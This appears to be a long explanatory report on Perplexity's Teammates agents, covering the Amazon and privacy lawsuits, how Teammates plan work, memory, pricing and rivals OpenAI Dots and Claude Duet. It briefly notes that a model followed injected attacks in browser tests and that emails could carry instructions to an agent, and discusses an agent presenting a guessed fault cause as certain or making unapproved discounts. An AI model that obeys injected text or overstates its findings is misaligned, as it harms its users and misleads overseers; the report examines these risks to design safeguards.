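In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction after finding strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". The injunction ordered Perplexity to stay out of those accounts while the case went on and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Perplexity appealed the next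 day, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered the appeal.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' account of how Comet works. The agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore held that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the agent as a tool much like an ordinary browser.

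The court found that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims and that the public interest favoured Perplexity. But it limited the ruling to the facts in front of it and left open whether companies that run agents might be liable under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. The appeal concerned only the injunction, so it didn't end the lawsuit. On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, arguing that the ruling takes away website owners' control over their sites. The petition was still undecided as of EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*.

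The August ruling's reasoning matters for Teammates because each Teammate has its own browser on a cloud machine. If it shops on Amazon, the request comes from that machine and not from the user's laptop, so Perplexity can't rely on the fact that helped it most in August. Amazon could argue that Perplexity itself is accessing its computers. Perplexity could reply that the user still gives the orders and owns the account, like someone using a rented remote desktop. The August ruling doesn't decide between those arguments. The risk is probably greatest for jobs that require logging in, since the March injunction was about password-protected accounts, while reading a public page such as Acme's price list raises a different question.

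### The suit over users' conversations

On 31 March 2026 a user from Utah, identified only as John Doe, filed a proposed class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google in San Francisco. According to PPC Land's *Lawsuit claims Perplexity shared AI chat data with Google and Meta secretly*, the complaint alleges that Perplexity put advertising trackers in its search engine and used them to pass private conversations to the other two companies. The trackers allegedly load as soon as a user logs in to the home page. The plaintiff says the sharing violated California privacy laws and let Meta and Google use the conversations to target advertising.

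The complaint also says that the sharing continued in Perplexity's "Incognito" mode. Perplexity first responded that nobody had served it with a lawsuit matching the description, so it couldn't verify that one existed, according to Shopifreaks' *Perplexity AI Sued for Allegedly Sharing User Conversations With Meta and Google* (2026). This response did not deny that the trackers sent the data. Meta pointed to prohibitions in its own rules.

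The reported allegations concern conversations with the search engine, not what an agent reads in a user's mailbox or files. They also involve no attacker, so a filter such as BrowseSafe would not stop trackers that a company had installed on its own site.

The case hasn't produced any payments. OpenClassActions' *Perplexity AI Chat Privacy Class Action (2026)* lists no settlement and no certified class, so no court has yet allowed the plaintiff to sue on behalf of other users. In late June, the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow was advertising for Perplexity account holders to bring claims. Its *Did Perplexity AI share your private conversations with third parties?* (2026) told them they might be entitled to up to $10,000 each.

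## How a Teammate takes on and carries out work

Accounts of how a Teammate works come from Perplexity rather than from outsiders who have followed a job to the end. Sina's *实现“躺平式办公* (2026), a Chinese report on the Mac version, states that it has no independent test results. The launch reports agree on the main steps and give enough detail to show where a job could go wrong.

### The role, the brief and the escalation rules

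A user can give each Teammate a role, a standing brief and rules for when to involve a person, as Kanchwala reports from the product page. The role is a short job description, such as market researcher or on-call engineer. The standing brief describes the Teammate's ongoing work and applies until the user changes it. Cross (2026) gives two examples of escalation rules in *Perplexity Teammates Work Overnight, Costing $200 Monthly*. The Teammate stops and asks when a proposed fix needs somebody's approval, or when it can't isolate a problem within 15 minutes.

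One of Perplexity's sample requests, which Releasebot reproduces, gives a Teammate its role, brief and escalation rule in two sentences. The user asks for a draft reply to every new support email, based on the firm's policies and order history, and adds, "Check with me before any refund." The role is customer support, and the brief covers all future emails as well as today's.

That rule doesn't cover every offer that costs the firm money. A customer whose parcel arrived broken might accept a replacement or a discount on the next order, and because neither is a refund, a Teammate could put either one in its draft without asking. An owner who is worried about the money would do better to require approval for any offer worth more than, say, $20. If the Teammate only drafts replies, somebody still reads each one before sending it, but telling it to answer the emails would remove that check.

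The sample request to track Acme and Globex has a similar gap, because it leaves the model to decide which news is important enough to report immediately. If the owner wants to hear about every price change above 5%, the brief has to include that number.

### From a broad goal to a report

Suppose the Teammate that watches Acme and Globex reports that Globex has cut its prices by 10%. The owner asks it to work out whether the firm should do the same. Sugue, whose article draws on Perplexity's documentation, gives the fullest account of what happens with a goal this broad. Applied to the price cut, it goes roughly like this:

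1. The Teammate breaks the goal into tasks. It needs Globex's full price list, Acme's response, customers' comments on public forums, and an estimate from the owner's sales spreadsheet of what a matching cut would cost.
2. It works out which tasks can run in parallel. These four don't depend on one another, but the recommendation depends on all of them.
3. It starts a sub-agent for each of the four. Every sub-agent has its own computer and carries out its task from start to finish.
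4. The Teammate collects the results and checks them.
5. It presents the finished work for the owner to review, in this case as a report with a recommendation.
6. It goes on watching the project and updates the work when it finds something new, for instance if Acme cuts its prices a week later.

In software jobs, step 5 can produce a pull request, which is a proposed code change that other people can review before anyone adopts it. It can also produce a configuration change, which is a change to the settings of a running system.

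Mistakes in the plan are probably the hardest to notice afterwards. Suppose the firm has a contract that guarantees its largest customer the lowest price it offers anyone. If the plan doesn't include reading that contract, all four sub-agents can do their work perfectly and the recommendation will still be wrong. The report will look complete, because nothing in it shows that a task is missing. Asking for the plan first would help, and reading it takes a minute.

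Giving each sub-agent its own computer keeps the sub-agents from interfering with each other. Four agents sharing one browser would keep navigating away from each other's pages, and two agents saving a file under the same name could overwrite each other's work. However, sub-agents on separate computers can't see each other's findings as they work, so the Teammate has to combine those findings at the end.

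The check in step 4 is more useful for some jobs than others. One example in Perplexity's documentation is making software faster, where a Teammate tries several approaches in parallel and reports the measured results. Timing each version shows which is fastest, even if the model predicted otherwise. For the Globex question, the Teammate can redo the arithmetic and reopen the price list, but it can't measure how many customers would leave if the firm kept its prices.

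The team can also grow during a job. According to Begeek's *Perplexity veut vous offrir une équipe de collaborateurs IA avec « Teammates »* (2026), Teammates can supervise others, check that their tasks are advancing, and bring in more Teammates and plan their work when the load increases. Sugue describes the extra workers only as additional agents, which could also mean sub-agents. A sub-agent's work ends when it delivers its part, while another Teammate has its own role and thread and may keep running. Both use credits, so it is worth checking which kind a Teammate has added.

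### The thread and the cloud desktop

According to Begeek, the user can see a Teammate's current and finished work in its thread, and can also give it more work, change its direction or ask for a progress report there. A Teammate keeps ten weeks of market reports and the owner's corrections in one conversation, whereas separate Computer tasks could spread the reports across ten.

Perplexity already summarises the older parts of long Computer conversations. If it does the same with Teammates' threads, which can last for months, a summary could leave out an instruction from the first week, such as a request to ignore Acme's student discounts. Lasting instructions are therefore probably safer in the standing brief or the project's instructions than in the chat.

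In November Perplexity added a setting that makes Computer hold new messages until it finishes its current turn and then take them one at a time, though it isn't clear whether the setting also covers Teammates. Users can edit or delete a waiting message, or send it at once if it is urgent. Holding messages suits follow-up requests such as "then make a budget", but works poorly for mid-job corrections such as "stop, that's last year's price list".

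The Teammate's computer is a virtual machine, a computer that runs as software on a larger machine in a data centre. It includes a browser, but the Teammate can use other services most quickly through plugins. For example, it can request all orders since 1 March and get a table back in one step. To set up a plugin, the user can ask for the connection in the chat, approve the permissions, and then tell the Teammate which Slack channels or code repositories to watch.

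On the many websites that have no plugin, the Teammate uses its browser much as a person would. To collect Globex's trade prices from a distributor's website, for example, it opens the site, finds the right category, sets the filter, reads the table and goes on to the next page. Each click can take another round of the agent loop, so a task that would need one plugin request may take a dozen rounds or more in the browser. If the distributor moves the filter or starts showing prices without tax, the agent may also fail to find the prices or, worse, record the wrong ones. But browsing lets the Teammate use far more websites than any list of plugins could cover, including those of small regional suppliers that nobody is likely to write a plugin for.

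### What a Teammate takes over from Computer

A Teammate doesn't start from nothing if its user already has Perplexity Computer. It can draw on the user's Computer tasks, skills, memory and tools, according to Releasebot. Someone setting up a Teammate has several places to put information, and each suits a different kind:

| Place | What it is for | Example from the price comparison |
|---|---|---|
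| Standing brief | The job and its limits | Watch Acme and Globex, and report price changes above 5% |
| Project | Files and instructions that several agents need | The firm's own price list |
| Skill | The method for one kind of task | How to convert trade prices into prices per unit |
| Memory | Facts and preferences from earlier work | The owner wants tables of no more than ten rows |

Perplexity released a personal version of this memory in July 2026, before it gave every project a Brain. The personal version collects information from a user's sessions, files, connected services and past decisions, and stores it as wiki pages about people, projects and preferences. It refreshes this information overnight. At the start of each session, the system gives the model a catalogue of the pages, so the model can open the page on Globex, for example, without reading all the others. Each memory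 links to its source, and users can delete the ones they don't want.

Perplexity reports that in its tests Brain made answers 25% more correct, improved recall by 16% and cut costs by 13% on tasks with earlier context. The July notes give no starting scores, so the 25% increase could mean going from 40% of answers correct to 50%, or from 72% to 90%. The tests also predate Teammates, and Perplexity doesn't claim that they cover an agent doing the same job for months.

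A stored mistake could do more damage in that kind of job. Suppose the Teammate saves a one-week promotional price as Globex's normal price. When the promotion ends, it reports a price rise that never happened, and the owner may raise prices in response. The owner can check the figure through the link to its source, but only if someone doubts it first.

Each project's shared memory, called the Brain, updates only once a day. If the owner decides in the morning to stop selling a product, another agent in the project may not find that decision in the Brain until the next day. Saving the decision in a project file would be quicker. Cross notes that later runs can use documents in a project's file store without another upload.

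### Schedules and triggers

Automations can start a Teammate's work while the user is away. They can use what earlier runs found and pause for review before an action with serious consequences. In one of Perplexity's examples, a supplier's email about a delay starts a run that finds the affected orders and drafts a recovery plan.

A schedule would be a poor choice for that job if the email were urgent, because with an hourly check it would wait half an hour on average and almost an hour at worst. But if every email were a trigger, a support inbox that gets 300 emails a day would start 300 runs. A check every half hour would need 48 runs a day, each handling about six emails. The schedule would probably use fewer credits, since the Teammate wouldn't have to load the firm's policies separately for each email.

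### Claude Opus 5.5 by default

Sub-agents use the same model as the Teammate that starts them, so they too run on Claude Opus 5.5 unless the user chooses otherwise. Users can also tell a Teammate to use different models for different tasks.

Cross gives a different account, in which the system chooses among up to 19 models and Claude Opus 4.6 does the central reasoning. This is the list from Computer's launch in February, repeated in November as if nothing had changed. Releasebot's copies of the company's notes record a series of changes in between, and Sugue supplies the last:

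| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| July | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 become available in Computer, and users can switch the coordinating model during a task |
| August | GPT-5.6 Terra becomes the default for Computer's sub-agents, and GPT-5.6 Luna the main model for scheduled automations |
| September | Users can choose a level of effort and let Perplexity select the model; GPT-6 Astra becomes available |
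| October | GPT-6.1 Sol takes over the lightest level of effort |
| November | New Teammates and their sub-agents start with Claude Opus 5.5 |

Computer originally chose a model for each part of a job. Under the November default, a new Teammate instead uses the same model for every agent on its team, though making pictures or video presumably still requires a specialised one.

When a Teammate uses the same model as its sub-agents, it may miss their mistakes when it checks their work. If Opus 5.5 tends to misread a certain kind of price table, the Teammate checking the figures may misread it in the same way. For an important job, the user could ask for a model from another company to do the checking. It could also make sense to use a cheaper model to collect prices and keep Opus 5.5 for the recommendation. The default model also matters for security, since Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed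 attacks far more often than GPT-6 Astra did in the BrowseSafe++ tests.

It isn't clear whether the November default model replaces the August default for scheduled work. If a Teammate's scheduled runs still use GPT-5.6 Luna, it could check Globex's prices overnight with one model and answer its owner's questions in the morning with another.

### Working with other Teammates and with colleagues

Teammates in the same project share its context, files and instructions but keep their own roles. They can also message each other when new information arrives. Suppose one Teammate finds that Globex has cut its prices while a second is preparing an advertisement that calls the owner's firm the cheapest in the region. The first can tell the second, which can then remove the claim before the advertisement appears. Without the message, the second might not learn of the cut until the project's memory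 next updates.

Teammates can pass on errors the same way. If the first Teammate mistakes the price of one unit for the price of a box and sends only the number, the second has no reason to question it. The owner could require every message about a price to include the date, the unit and a link to the page. Instructions like this belong in the project, where all its Teammates can use them.

One Teammate can also work on several assignments in parallel, according to Punto Informatico's *Perplexity lancia i Teammates*. A user with five jobs can therefore give them all to one Teammate or split them among five. A single Teammate keeps everything in one thread, so no messages have to pass between Teammates. Using five keeps unrelated work apart, so a correction meant for the advertisements is less likely to affect the replies to customers. Separate Teammates seem better when the jobs need different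 escalation rules.

People other than the owner mostly interact with a Teammate in Slack. The owner can share the Teammate's chat in Perplexity's app, but others can only read it, not write in it. Colleagues can work with the Teammate in the Slack channels it monitors. It can also follow up with them, for example by asking a warehouse manager when a late delivery will arrive and asking again the next morning if the manager hasn't replied.

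This arrangement could lead to conflicting instructions. If a salesperson in a Slack channel tells the Teammate to stop watching Acme, the request contradicts the owner's brief, and the launch reports don't explain which should prevail. The owner can settle this in advance by writing in the brief that anyone in the channel may ask questions but only the owner may change the job.

Srinivas, the chief executive, expects organisations to eventually have hundreds of Teammates for each person. Punto Informatico asks who would then give the orders, check the work and take responsibility when something goes wrong. If one person had 200 Teammates and each needed one two-minute decision a day, those decisions alone would take six hours and forty minutes. At that scale, Teammates would have to settle most of each other's questions, and people would see only a small part of the work done on their behalf.

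### An on-call engineer at two in the morning

Software companies keep an engineer on call to deal with faults outside working hours. Perplexity suggests this role for a Teammate, which would investigate alerts and open requests for fixes. Its documentation also describes investigating problems using GitHub, which hosts the code; Linear, where teams track bugs and other tasks; and Datadog, which monitors running software.

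Suppose an online shop gives a Teammate this role. The brief is to investigate every alert from the payment system and propose a fix. The Teammate must not put a fix into operation until an engineer approves it, and if it can't isolate the fault within 15 minutes, it must contact the engineer on call. The night might go like this:

1. At 2:10, Datadog sends an alert that failed payments have risen from 1% to 12%. The alert triggers a run.
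2. The Teammate starts three sub-agents. One looks in Datadog for what the failed payments have in common, another lists recent code changes on GitHub, and the last searches Linear for similar faults in the past.
3. By 2:17, the first has found that every additional failure was a payment in euros. The second has found a change to the rounding of foreign currencies that went live at 1:55. The search in Linear has turned up nothing.
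4. The timing makes the rounding change a suspect but doesn't prove that it caused the fault. A sub-agent sends the same test payment through the old code and the new code on its own computer, and only the new code fails.
5. At 2:22, the Teammate has isolated the fault. It opens a pull request that reverses the change, attaches the test results and asks an engineer for approval.
6. An engineer approves the request and the old code goes back into operation. The Teammate keeps watching until failed payments return to about 1%.

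On another night the cause might be a breakdown at the bank that processes the shop's cards. The old and new code would both fail the test, and no recent change would explain the failure. At 2:25 the Teammate would have to stop investigating alone and contact the engineer, ideally with a list of what it had already ruled out.

The engineer has to wake up on both nights, either to approve the fix or to take over the search. For serious faults at night, the Teammate therefore mainly saves time on the investigation. The engineer could sleep through only if the Teammate were allowed to deploy its own fixes, which is a much bigger step.

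If the shop handles 20 payments a minute, an increase in the failure rate from 1% to 12% means about 33 additional failed payments over the 15 minutes. A team might reasonably give a Teammate five minutes for the payment system and an hour for an internal sales report that nobody will read until morning.

The rule's reliability depends on how the system enforces it. If the time limit exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions, the model has to keep track of the time itself, and it may be slow to stop while it is waiting for sub-agents. A timer in the harness would be more reliable, because it could send the message whatever the model was doing. The launch reports don't explain which method Perplexity uses. They mention Slack messages, but a Slack message at 2:25 may not wake anybody, so a careful team would connect the Teammate to a service that rings the engineer's phone.

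The word "isolate" is also a weak point. If the Teammate had stopped at step 3 and blamed the rounding change, it would have considered the fault isolated, and the time limit would not have applied. It would then have sent the engineer a pull request that presented the cause as certain, based on timing alone. The team can prevent this by specifying in the rule that a fault is isolated only when a test reproduces it with the suspected cause and not without it.

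### The customer who stops ordering

A sales Teammate could watch for regular customers who stop ordering. The main difficulty is noticing that they have stopped. Unlike a failing payment system, a customer who moves to a competitor doesn't set off an alert, so the Teammate has to check the order history on a schedule. Similarly, in one of Perplexity's October examples, Computer summarises the account and drafts the next step if an important customer hasn't replied for four days.

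A Teammate watching for missed orders works better if it compares each customer with their own ordering habits. Suppose a coffee wholesaler supplies a café that orders every two weeks and a hotel that orders every three months. A rule to report anyone who hasn't ordered for 30 days would be two weeks late for the café and would raise a false alarm about the hotel four times a year. If the Teammate instead reports a gap one and a half times as long as usual, it flags the café after 21 days and the hotel after 135. The wholesaler could save that calculation as a skill so that the Teammate does it the same way every morning.

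An ordinary program could do the same calculation for almost nothing, and a business with thousands of customers should probably use one. An agent is more useful for finding out why the orders stopped. When the café reaches day 21, the Teammate can search the wholesaler's mailbox for a complaint, look for an unpaid invoice, check online whether the café has closed, and ask the salesperson in Slack. It then drafts a message to the café, but an escalation rule requires it to ask before offering a discount.

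The draft should depend on what the search finds. If the café is closed for repairs until January, it's best to make a note and write again when it reopens. If the café complained about stale beans in its last email and nobody answered, the wholesaler owes it an apology, and a cheerful message offering 10% off the next delivery could lose the customer for good.

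## Access, price and running cost since the launch

At first Teammates worked only on the web. It is now available on more devices, but Perplexity still appears to limit it to individual Max subscribers. Cross dates the launch to 4 November 2026. AiSeek compares two Asian reports, one of which also gives the 4th while the other gives the 5th, perhaps because an afternoon announcement in California comes out the next day in Taiwan. Sugue writes that the business plans did not include Teammates "by default", which may mean that a company can ask for it. According to Releasebot, Perplexity released its new plugins in a similar way that week, letting administrators at some larger business customers opt in early.

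### From the web to the iPhone and the Mac

Reports conflict on when the iPhone version arrived. On 6 November Kanchwala wrote that mobile and desktop versions were coming soon. A day later Begeek listed the web and iOS, the iPhone's operating system. But late on 13 November Levytam (2026), in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates' AI Agents for Ongoing Projects*, still described iOS as "coming soon". Less than three hours later, Sina reported that Teammates had come to the Mac app and was already on iOS.

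The iPhone version most likely opened on 6 or 7 November. Two reports published a week apart describe it as available. Levytam's report does not, but it matches what Perplexity was telling people at launch, so Levytam may have relied on the original announcement.

Each Teammate has its desktop in the cloud, so it presumably still works there when the user talks to it through the Mac app. The app is easy to confuse with the fully local version of Computer, which Perplexity also released for Macs in November and which runs the model on the Mac itself.

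The Mac release is the latest expansion on record. As of early December, Perplexity doesn't appear to have opened Teammates to Pro subscribers, included it as standard in its business plans, or added it to its Android and Windows apps. Windows users can presumably use the web version.

A month without Pro access is normal for Perplexity. Comet reached Pro subscribers five weeks after Max subscribers, and on the same schedule they would get Teammates around 9 December. When Computer came out in February, Fortune (2026) reported that Pro and business users would get it within weeks. In the spring, Perplexity opened Personal Computer to everyone with a Mac, within the credit limits of their plans, about a month after releasing it to Max subscribers, according to Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users*.

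Pro access would not cover the ongoing cost of running a Teammate, because Pro includes no monthly credits. A new subscriber may get 4,000 credits once, worth $40, and has to buy any more. A Teammate that used $1 of credits a day would cost $30 a month, more than the $20 Pro plan.

### What the Max plan pays for

Max costs $200 a month. The $167 that some reports give is the annual price divided by twelve, and Perplexity offers annual billing only on the web. Someone who bought Pro on the web can avoid paying for two subscriptions by upgrading there, since upgrading in the mobile app starts a second subscription while the first continues. Paying for a year of Max now is risky for someone who mainly wants Teammates, because Pro subscribers may get it soon. Outside the EU, Britain and a few other countries, buyers have 48 hours to request a refund on an annual plan.

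The Max plan includes 10,000 credits a month, worth $100 at 100 credits to the dollar, or half the monthly price. Unspent credits expire at the end of the billing month. These terms come from Perplexity's help page on 2 September, two months before Teammates launched. Cross reported the same allowance in November.

Kanchwala reports that Max subscribers can use Teammates free for a promotional period, after which Teammates draw on the plan's credits. The launch reports give no end date for the promotion. New Max subscribers may also get a one-time bonus of 35,000 credits, which lasts 30 days and would bring their first month's credits to $450, compared with $100 in later months. An early user could therefore run several standing jobs for weeks at no extra charge and have little idea what they will cost in January.

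Perplexity publishes typical ranges for Computer tasks. The last column below shows how many of each the monthly allowance would cover.

| Size of task | Perplexity's example | Credits | Cost | Tasks per month from 10,000 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Summarise an earnings call | 100–350 | $1–$3.50 | 28–100 |
| Complex | Report on competitors' prices and features | 350–950 | $3.50–$9.50 | 10–28 |
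| Heavy | Pitch deck with market sizing and financials | 875–2,275 | $8.75–$22.75 | 4–11 |
| Mega | Dashboard built on collected competitor data | 2,400–9,800 | $24–$98 | 1–4 |

Perplexity doesn't guarantee these ranges, and its help page gives two different ones for the smallest tasks. The summary at the top of the page puts a light task at 15 to 70 credits, roughly a fifth of the range in the table. The difference matters little for an occasional request but a great deal for an agent that repeats a small task all month.

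### What happens at zero credits

By default, when a Max subscriber runs out of credits, Perplexity pauses running tasks and blocks new ones until the user buys more credits or the next month's allowance arrives. It saves the work, emails the user and resumes the tasks on its own once there are credits again. Users can turn on auto-refill, which automatically buys more credits when a Max balance falls to 2,500.

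That protects the user's bank account but interrupts the work. If the owner who tracks Acme and Globex runs out of credits ten days before the next allowance, the Teammate stops watching for ten days, and the only sign of this is the email about credits. Globex could cut its prices on the second day, and the owner wouldn't hear about it from the Teammate until the new billing month.

Perplexity caps how much a user can spend on extra credits each month. The cap starts at $200, and the user can raise it to $5,000. It doesn't include the subscription, so a monthly subscriber can spend up to $400 a month before tax under the starting cap, which would buy 30,000 credits including the monthly allowance. With the cap at $5,000, the total could reach $5,200. A user who turns on auto-refill also sets a separate monthly limit for it, which can be lower than the cap.

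A user who tested Computer for HackerNoon praised its speed and accuracy. Despite doubts about the credit system, the user called these limits "solid spending guardrails". They are better than those of many cloud services, where a forgotten program can run up charges for weeks, but they have gaps. Perplexity says that tasks pause when the balance reaches zero. It also says that a task already under way can keep running until it finishes and push the balance below zero, in which case the next allowance or purchase covers the shortfall. It isn't clear which rule applies to a Teammate in the middle of a long job.

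If a task fails because of an error on Perplexity's side, the company restores the credits. It doesn't restore them if the user stops the task partway or if the task finishes with a disappointing result, such as a comparison of the wrong products.

### The $21.71 research task

The launch coverage gives a dollar figure for only one specific job. Cross writes that a broad research task at the "Ultra" effort level, with four agents running in parallel, costs $21.71. That price is probably for Perplexity's Agent API, which lets developers use its agents in their own software, rather than for Teammates. According to Releasebot, Perplexity added an "ultra" level to the API in November for broad research, which runs three agents in parallel and then merges their findings. Cross may have counted a fourth agent that does the merging. Computer also has an Ultra effort setting, but Perplexity's description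 of the API level matches Cross's much more closely. Perplexity bills API use separately from Max, so a subscriber's credits wouldn't pay for it.

The figure is still a reasonable stand-in for a large job. It equals 2,171 credits, near the top of Perplexity's range for heavy tasks. At that price:

- The 10,000 monthly credits cover four tasks, with about $13 left over.
- $200 of extra credits, the default cap, buys nine more.
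- $5,000 of extra credits, the highest cap, buys 230.

So a subscriber could run about one task of this size a week without paying extra. Running one every working day, or about 22 a month, would cost $478. After the $100 of included credits, the subscriber would have to raise the cap and pay the remaining $378 on top of the subscription.

### Why watching and working in parallel are expensive

According to Sugue, running several agents at once, large files and frequent automations all use more credits. All three increase the amount of text that models have to process.

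Running agents in parallel finishes a job sooner, but the total work stays the same. The restaurant campaign described earlier took one agent 50 minutes or three agents 30, with 50 minutes of work done in both cases. The three agents would probably use slightly more credits, because each needs its own copy of the instructions and the Teammate has to read everything they send back. Parallel agents also use credits faster. If a job goes wrong, four agents can waste as many credits in 15 minutes as one would in an hour, so the user has less time to step in.

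A large file can cost credits more than once, because it stays in the agent's record. If a Teammate opens a 100-page contract and then takes 20 more steps, the user may be charged for the contract at every step. Model suppliers do charge for repeated text, though usually at a lower rate. It would be cheaper to have the Teammate save the relevant clauses and work from those.

Monitoring is expensive because every check uses credits and most checks find nothing. The next table shows the cost of one monitoring job over 30 days. It uses Perplexity's two figures for the cheapest light task, 15 and 100 credits, and the highest figure for a light task, 350 credits.

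| How often it checks | Runs | At 15 credits | At 100 credits | At 350 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 30 | $4.50 | $30 | $105 |
| Every four hours | 180 | $27 | $180 | $630 |
| Every hour | 720 | $108 | $720 | $2,520 |

Even at the lowest figure, 15 credits each, hourly checks use slightly more than the monthly allowance. A very simple check might use fewer, particularly with a cheaper model than the default Claude Opus 5.5, but Perplexity hasn't published a figure for one. Daily checks almost always fit within the allowance and are often enough to track a competitor's price list.

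Using an ordinary program to watch for changes reduces the running cost. The program can check a page every few minutes at almost no cost and email the user when the text changes, and that email can trigger the Teammate. If Acme and Globex change their pages six times a month between them, the Teammate runs six times instead of 720. It still has to determine whether each change is a price cut or something irrelevant, such as a new office photograph.

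Perplexity's account page breaks down credit use by thread. Since each Teammate has one lasting thread, the page should show how many credits each one uses. A week of real use will give a subscriber a better idea of the cost than any of the estimates above. Subscribers would be wise to check the page before the free period ends, if it records free use.

### The cost of hundreds of Teammates per person

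Kanchwala reports that Srinivas eventually expects each person to have hundreds of Teammates. The current Max plan would cover little work by that many. If a subscriber divided the monthly allowance equally among 200 Teammates, each would get 50 credits, or 50 cents' worth of work a month.

If each of the 200 instead did one job every working day, they would do 4,400 jobs in a month of 22 working days. At today's credit price, with no bulk discount, those jobs would cost one person $4,400 a month at 100 credits each, which is just under the highest cap. At 350 credits each, they would cost $15,400, more than most office workers earn in a month. If every job cost as much as the $21.71 research task, the monthly bill would be about $95,500.

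The low end is more reasonable than it looks. If the cheapest jobs use only 15 credits, 200 Teammates would cost $660 a month. Many Teammates, such as one that prepares the annual accounts, would also be idle most of the time. If each worked one day in five, the $4,400 would fall to $880, which a business might well pay for a busy manager. At $880 per employee, a company with 50 employees would still pay $44,000 a month, so the Teammates would have to save a lot of paid time or bring in new business.

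Prices may also fall. In November, Perplexity said that the medium level of its Agent API was almost 90% cheaper and that the xhigh level cost about a quarter of what it had in August. A similar cut for Teammates would make the forecast much cheaper, but Perplexity hasn't announced one and doesn't control what Anthropic charges for the default model.

Srinivas was talking about organisations, most of which can't use Teammates yet. Their current subscription plans would also need to change. Enterprise Max includes 15,000 credits per user each month, and Enterprise Pro includes 500. Split among 200 Teammates, those 500 credits would give each one 2.5 cents' worth of work a month.

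## Teammates compared with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, its always-on agents, to subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, a tenth of the price of Perplexity Max. Claude Duet is harder to get because Anthropic still runs a waiting list, but it uses the same model as a new Teammate. All three products keep working while the user is away, connect to the user's accounts and ask before taking some actions. They differ most in the number of agents each person is expected to have. Perplexity offers a separate agent for each role, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mainly offer each person one assistant that monitors everything.

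### Dots

OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September at DevDay, its developer conference. It calls each agent a dot and draws it as a fuzzy, brightly coloured character that the user can name. The technical design is close to that of Teammates. Each dot runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own cloud computer with a browser. Plugins link it to over 4,000 apps, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). Users can talk or write to their dot in ChatGPT and also reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams.

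Users can also text their dot from an iPhone or an Android phone. OpenAI says a dot can exchange texts only with its user. This stops strangers from texting it instructions, but an email in a connected inbox could still contain some. The texts pass through Linq, a separate messaging company, so another business handles requests that may be private.

To set up a dot, the user connects some apps, gives it a goal and decides what it may do on its own. The dot starts with whatever ChatGPT already has in memory, so a long-time ChatGPT user has less to explain. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* suggests a presentation as one of the first projects. The dot gathers data and customer feedback, looks into what has changed, and updates the slides as new information comes in. The user can pause the dot at any time.

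Dots have a setting called Custom Rules, which seems to serve much the same purpose as a Teammate's escalation rules. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts, which could help with cases the user didn't think of. For example, the sample brief for customer support required a Teammate to ask before any refund but not before offering a discount. A dot with the same rule would have the same gap, but the separate check might still stop an unusually large discount if OpenAI has built it to treat promises of money as risky.

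OpenAI first presented Dots as a tool for work, but its December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, begins with household uses. In one example, a dot notices, without being asked, that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks whether the shop matches lower prices and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The dot has to know about the purchase, presumably from a receipt in the user's email, and keep checking the price afterwards. A Teammate works from a standing brief, so somebody would normally have to tell it to watch the prices of recent purchases. With a dot, the user doesn't have to think of the task, but the dot has to read widely through the user's accounts to find it.

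Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a dot named Kicker around the time of the launch. Kicker turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped fill in a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, looking things up on city websites and checking budget documents. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Newton was more impressed with Dots than with other agents he had tried, and called it highly capable and intuitive.

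The insurance form is the most interesting of these, because the facts were in several places and the dot had to find them. A small business owner would also be glad to hand over this kind of dull job. Still, this was limited testing by one person, and Newton could check most of the results within minutes. It gives little evidence of how well a dot would manage the same inbox for three months. Teammates has had even less public testing.

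At launch, OpenAI released Dots gradually to its Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise customers. The Pro plan comes in $100, $200 and $500 versions, so the lowest price for an individual was about $100. Nine weeks later, the December release lowered it to $20 and added the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Users of the individual plans must be at least 18.

It is less clear what a subscriber gets for the money. In October OpenAI planned to reduce usage limits for people on the $200 plan. After complaints it instead doubled the limits on all three Pro plans and said it would continue the extended limits for Dots (McNeal, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, 2026). Large companies won't start paying for Dots until 14 January 2027, eight weeks later than OpenAI first planned (Digital Matters, *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14,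 2027 for Enterprise*, 2026). Much like early users of Teammates, early users of Dots can therefore find out whether the agent is useful, but not yet what it costs in a normal month.

### Claude Duet

Anthropic's launch post and *Release notes* both date Duet to 21 October, though some news outlets give the 22nd. Duet is a separate app for iPhones and Android phones, and also works on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) names professionals and small business owners as the intended users, particularly those with more to do than they can keep track of.

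Each morning Duet sends the user a short brief on the most important items in their connected apps. It checks those apps for the rest of the day and messages the user only if something needs attention. Users can also give it jobs, such as arranging a meeting, preparing a sales forecast or building a web app. Anthropic presents Duet's main strength as its judgement about what needs the user, what can wait and when to ask first.

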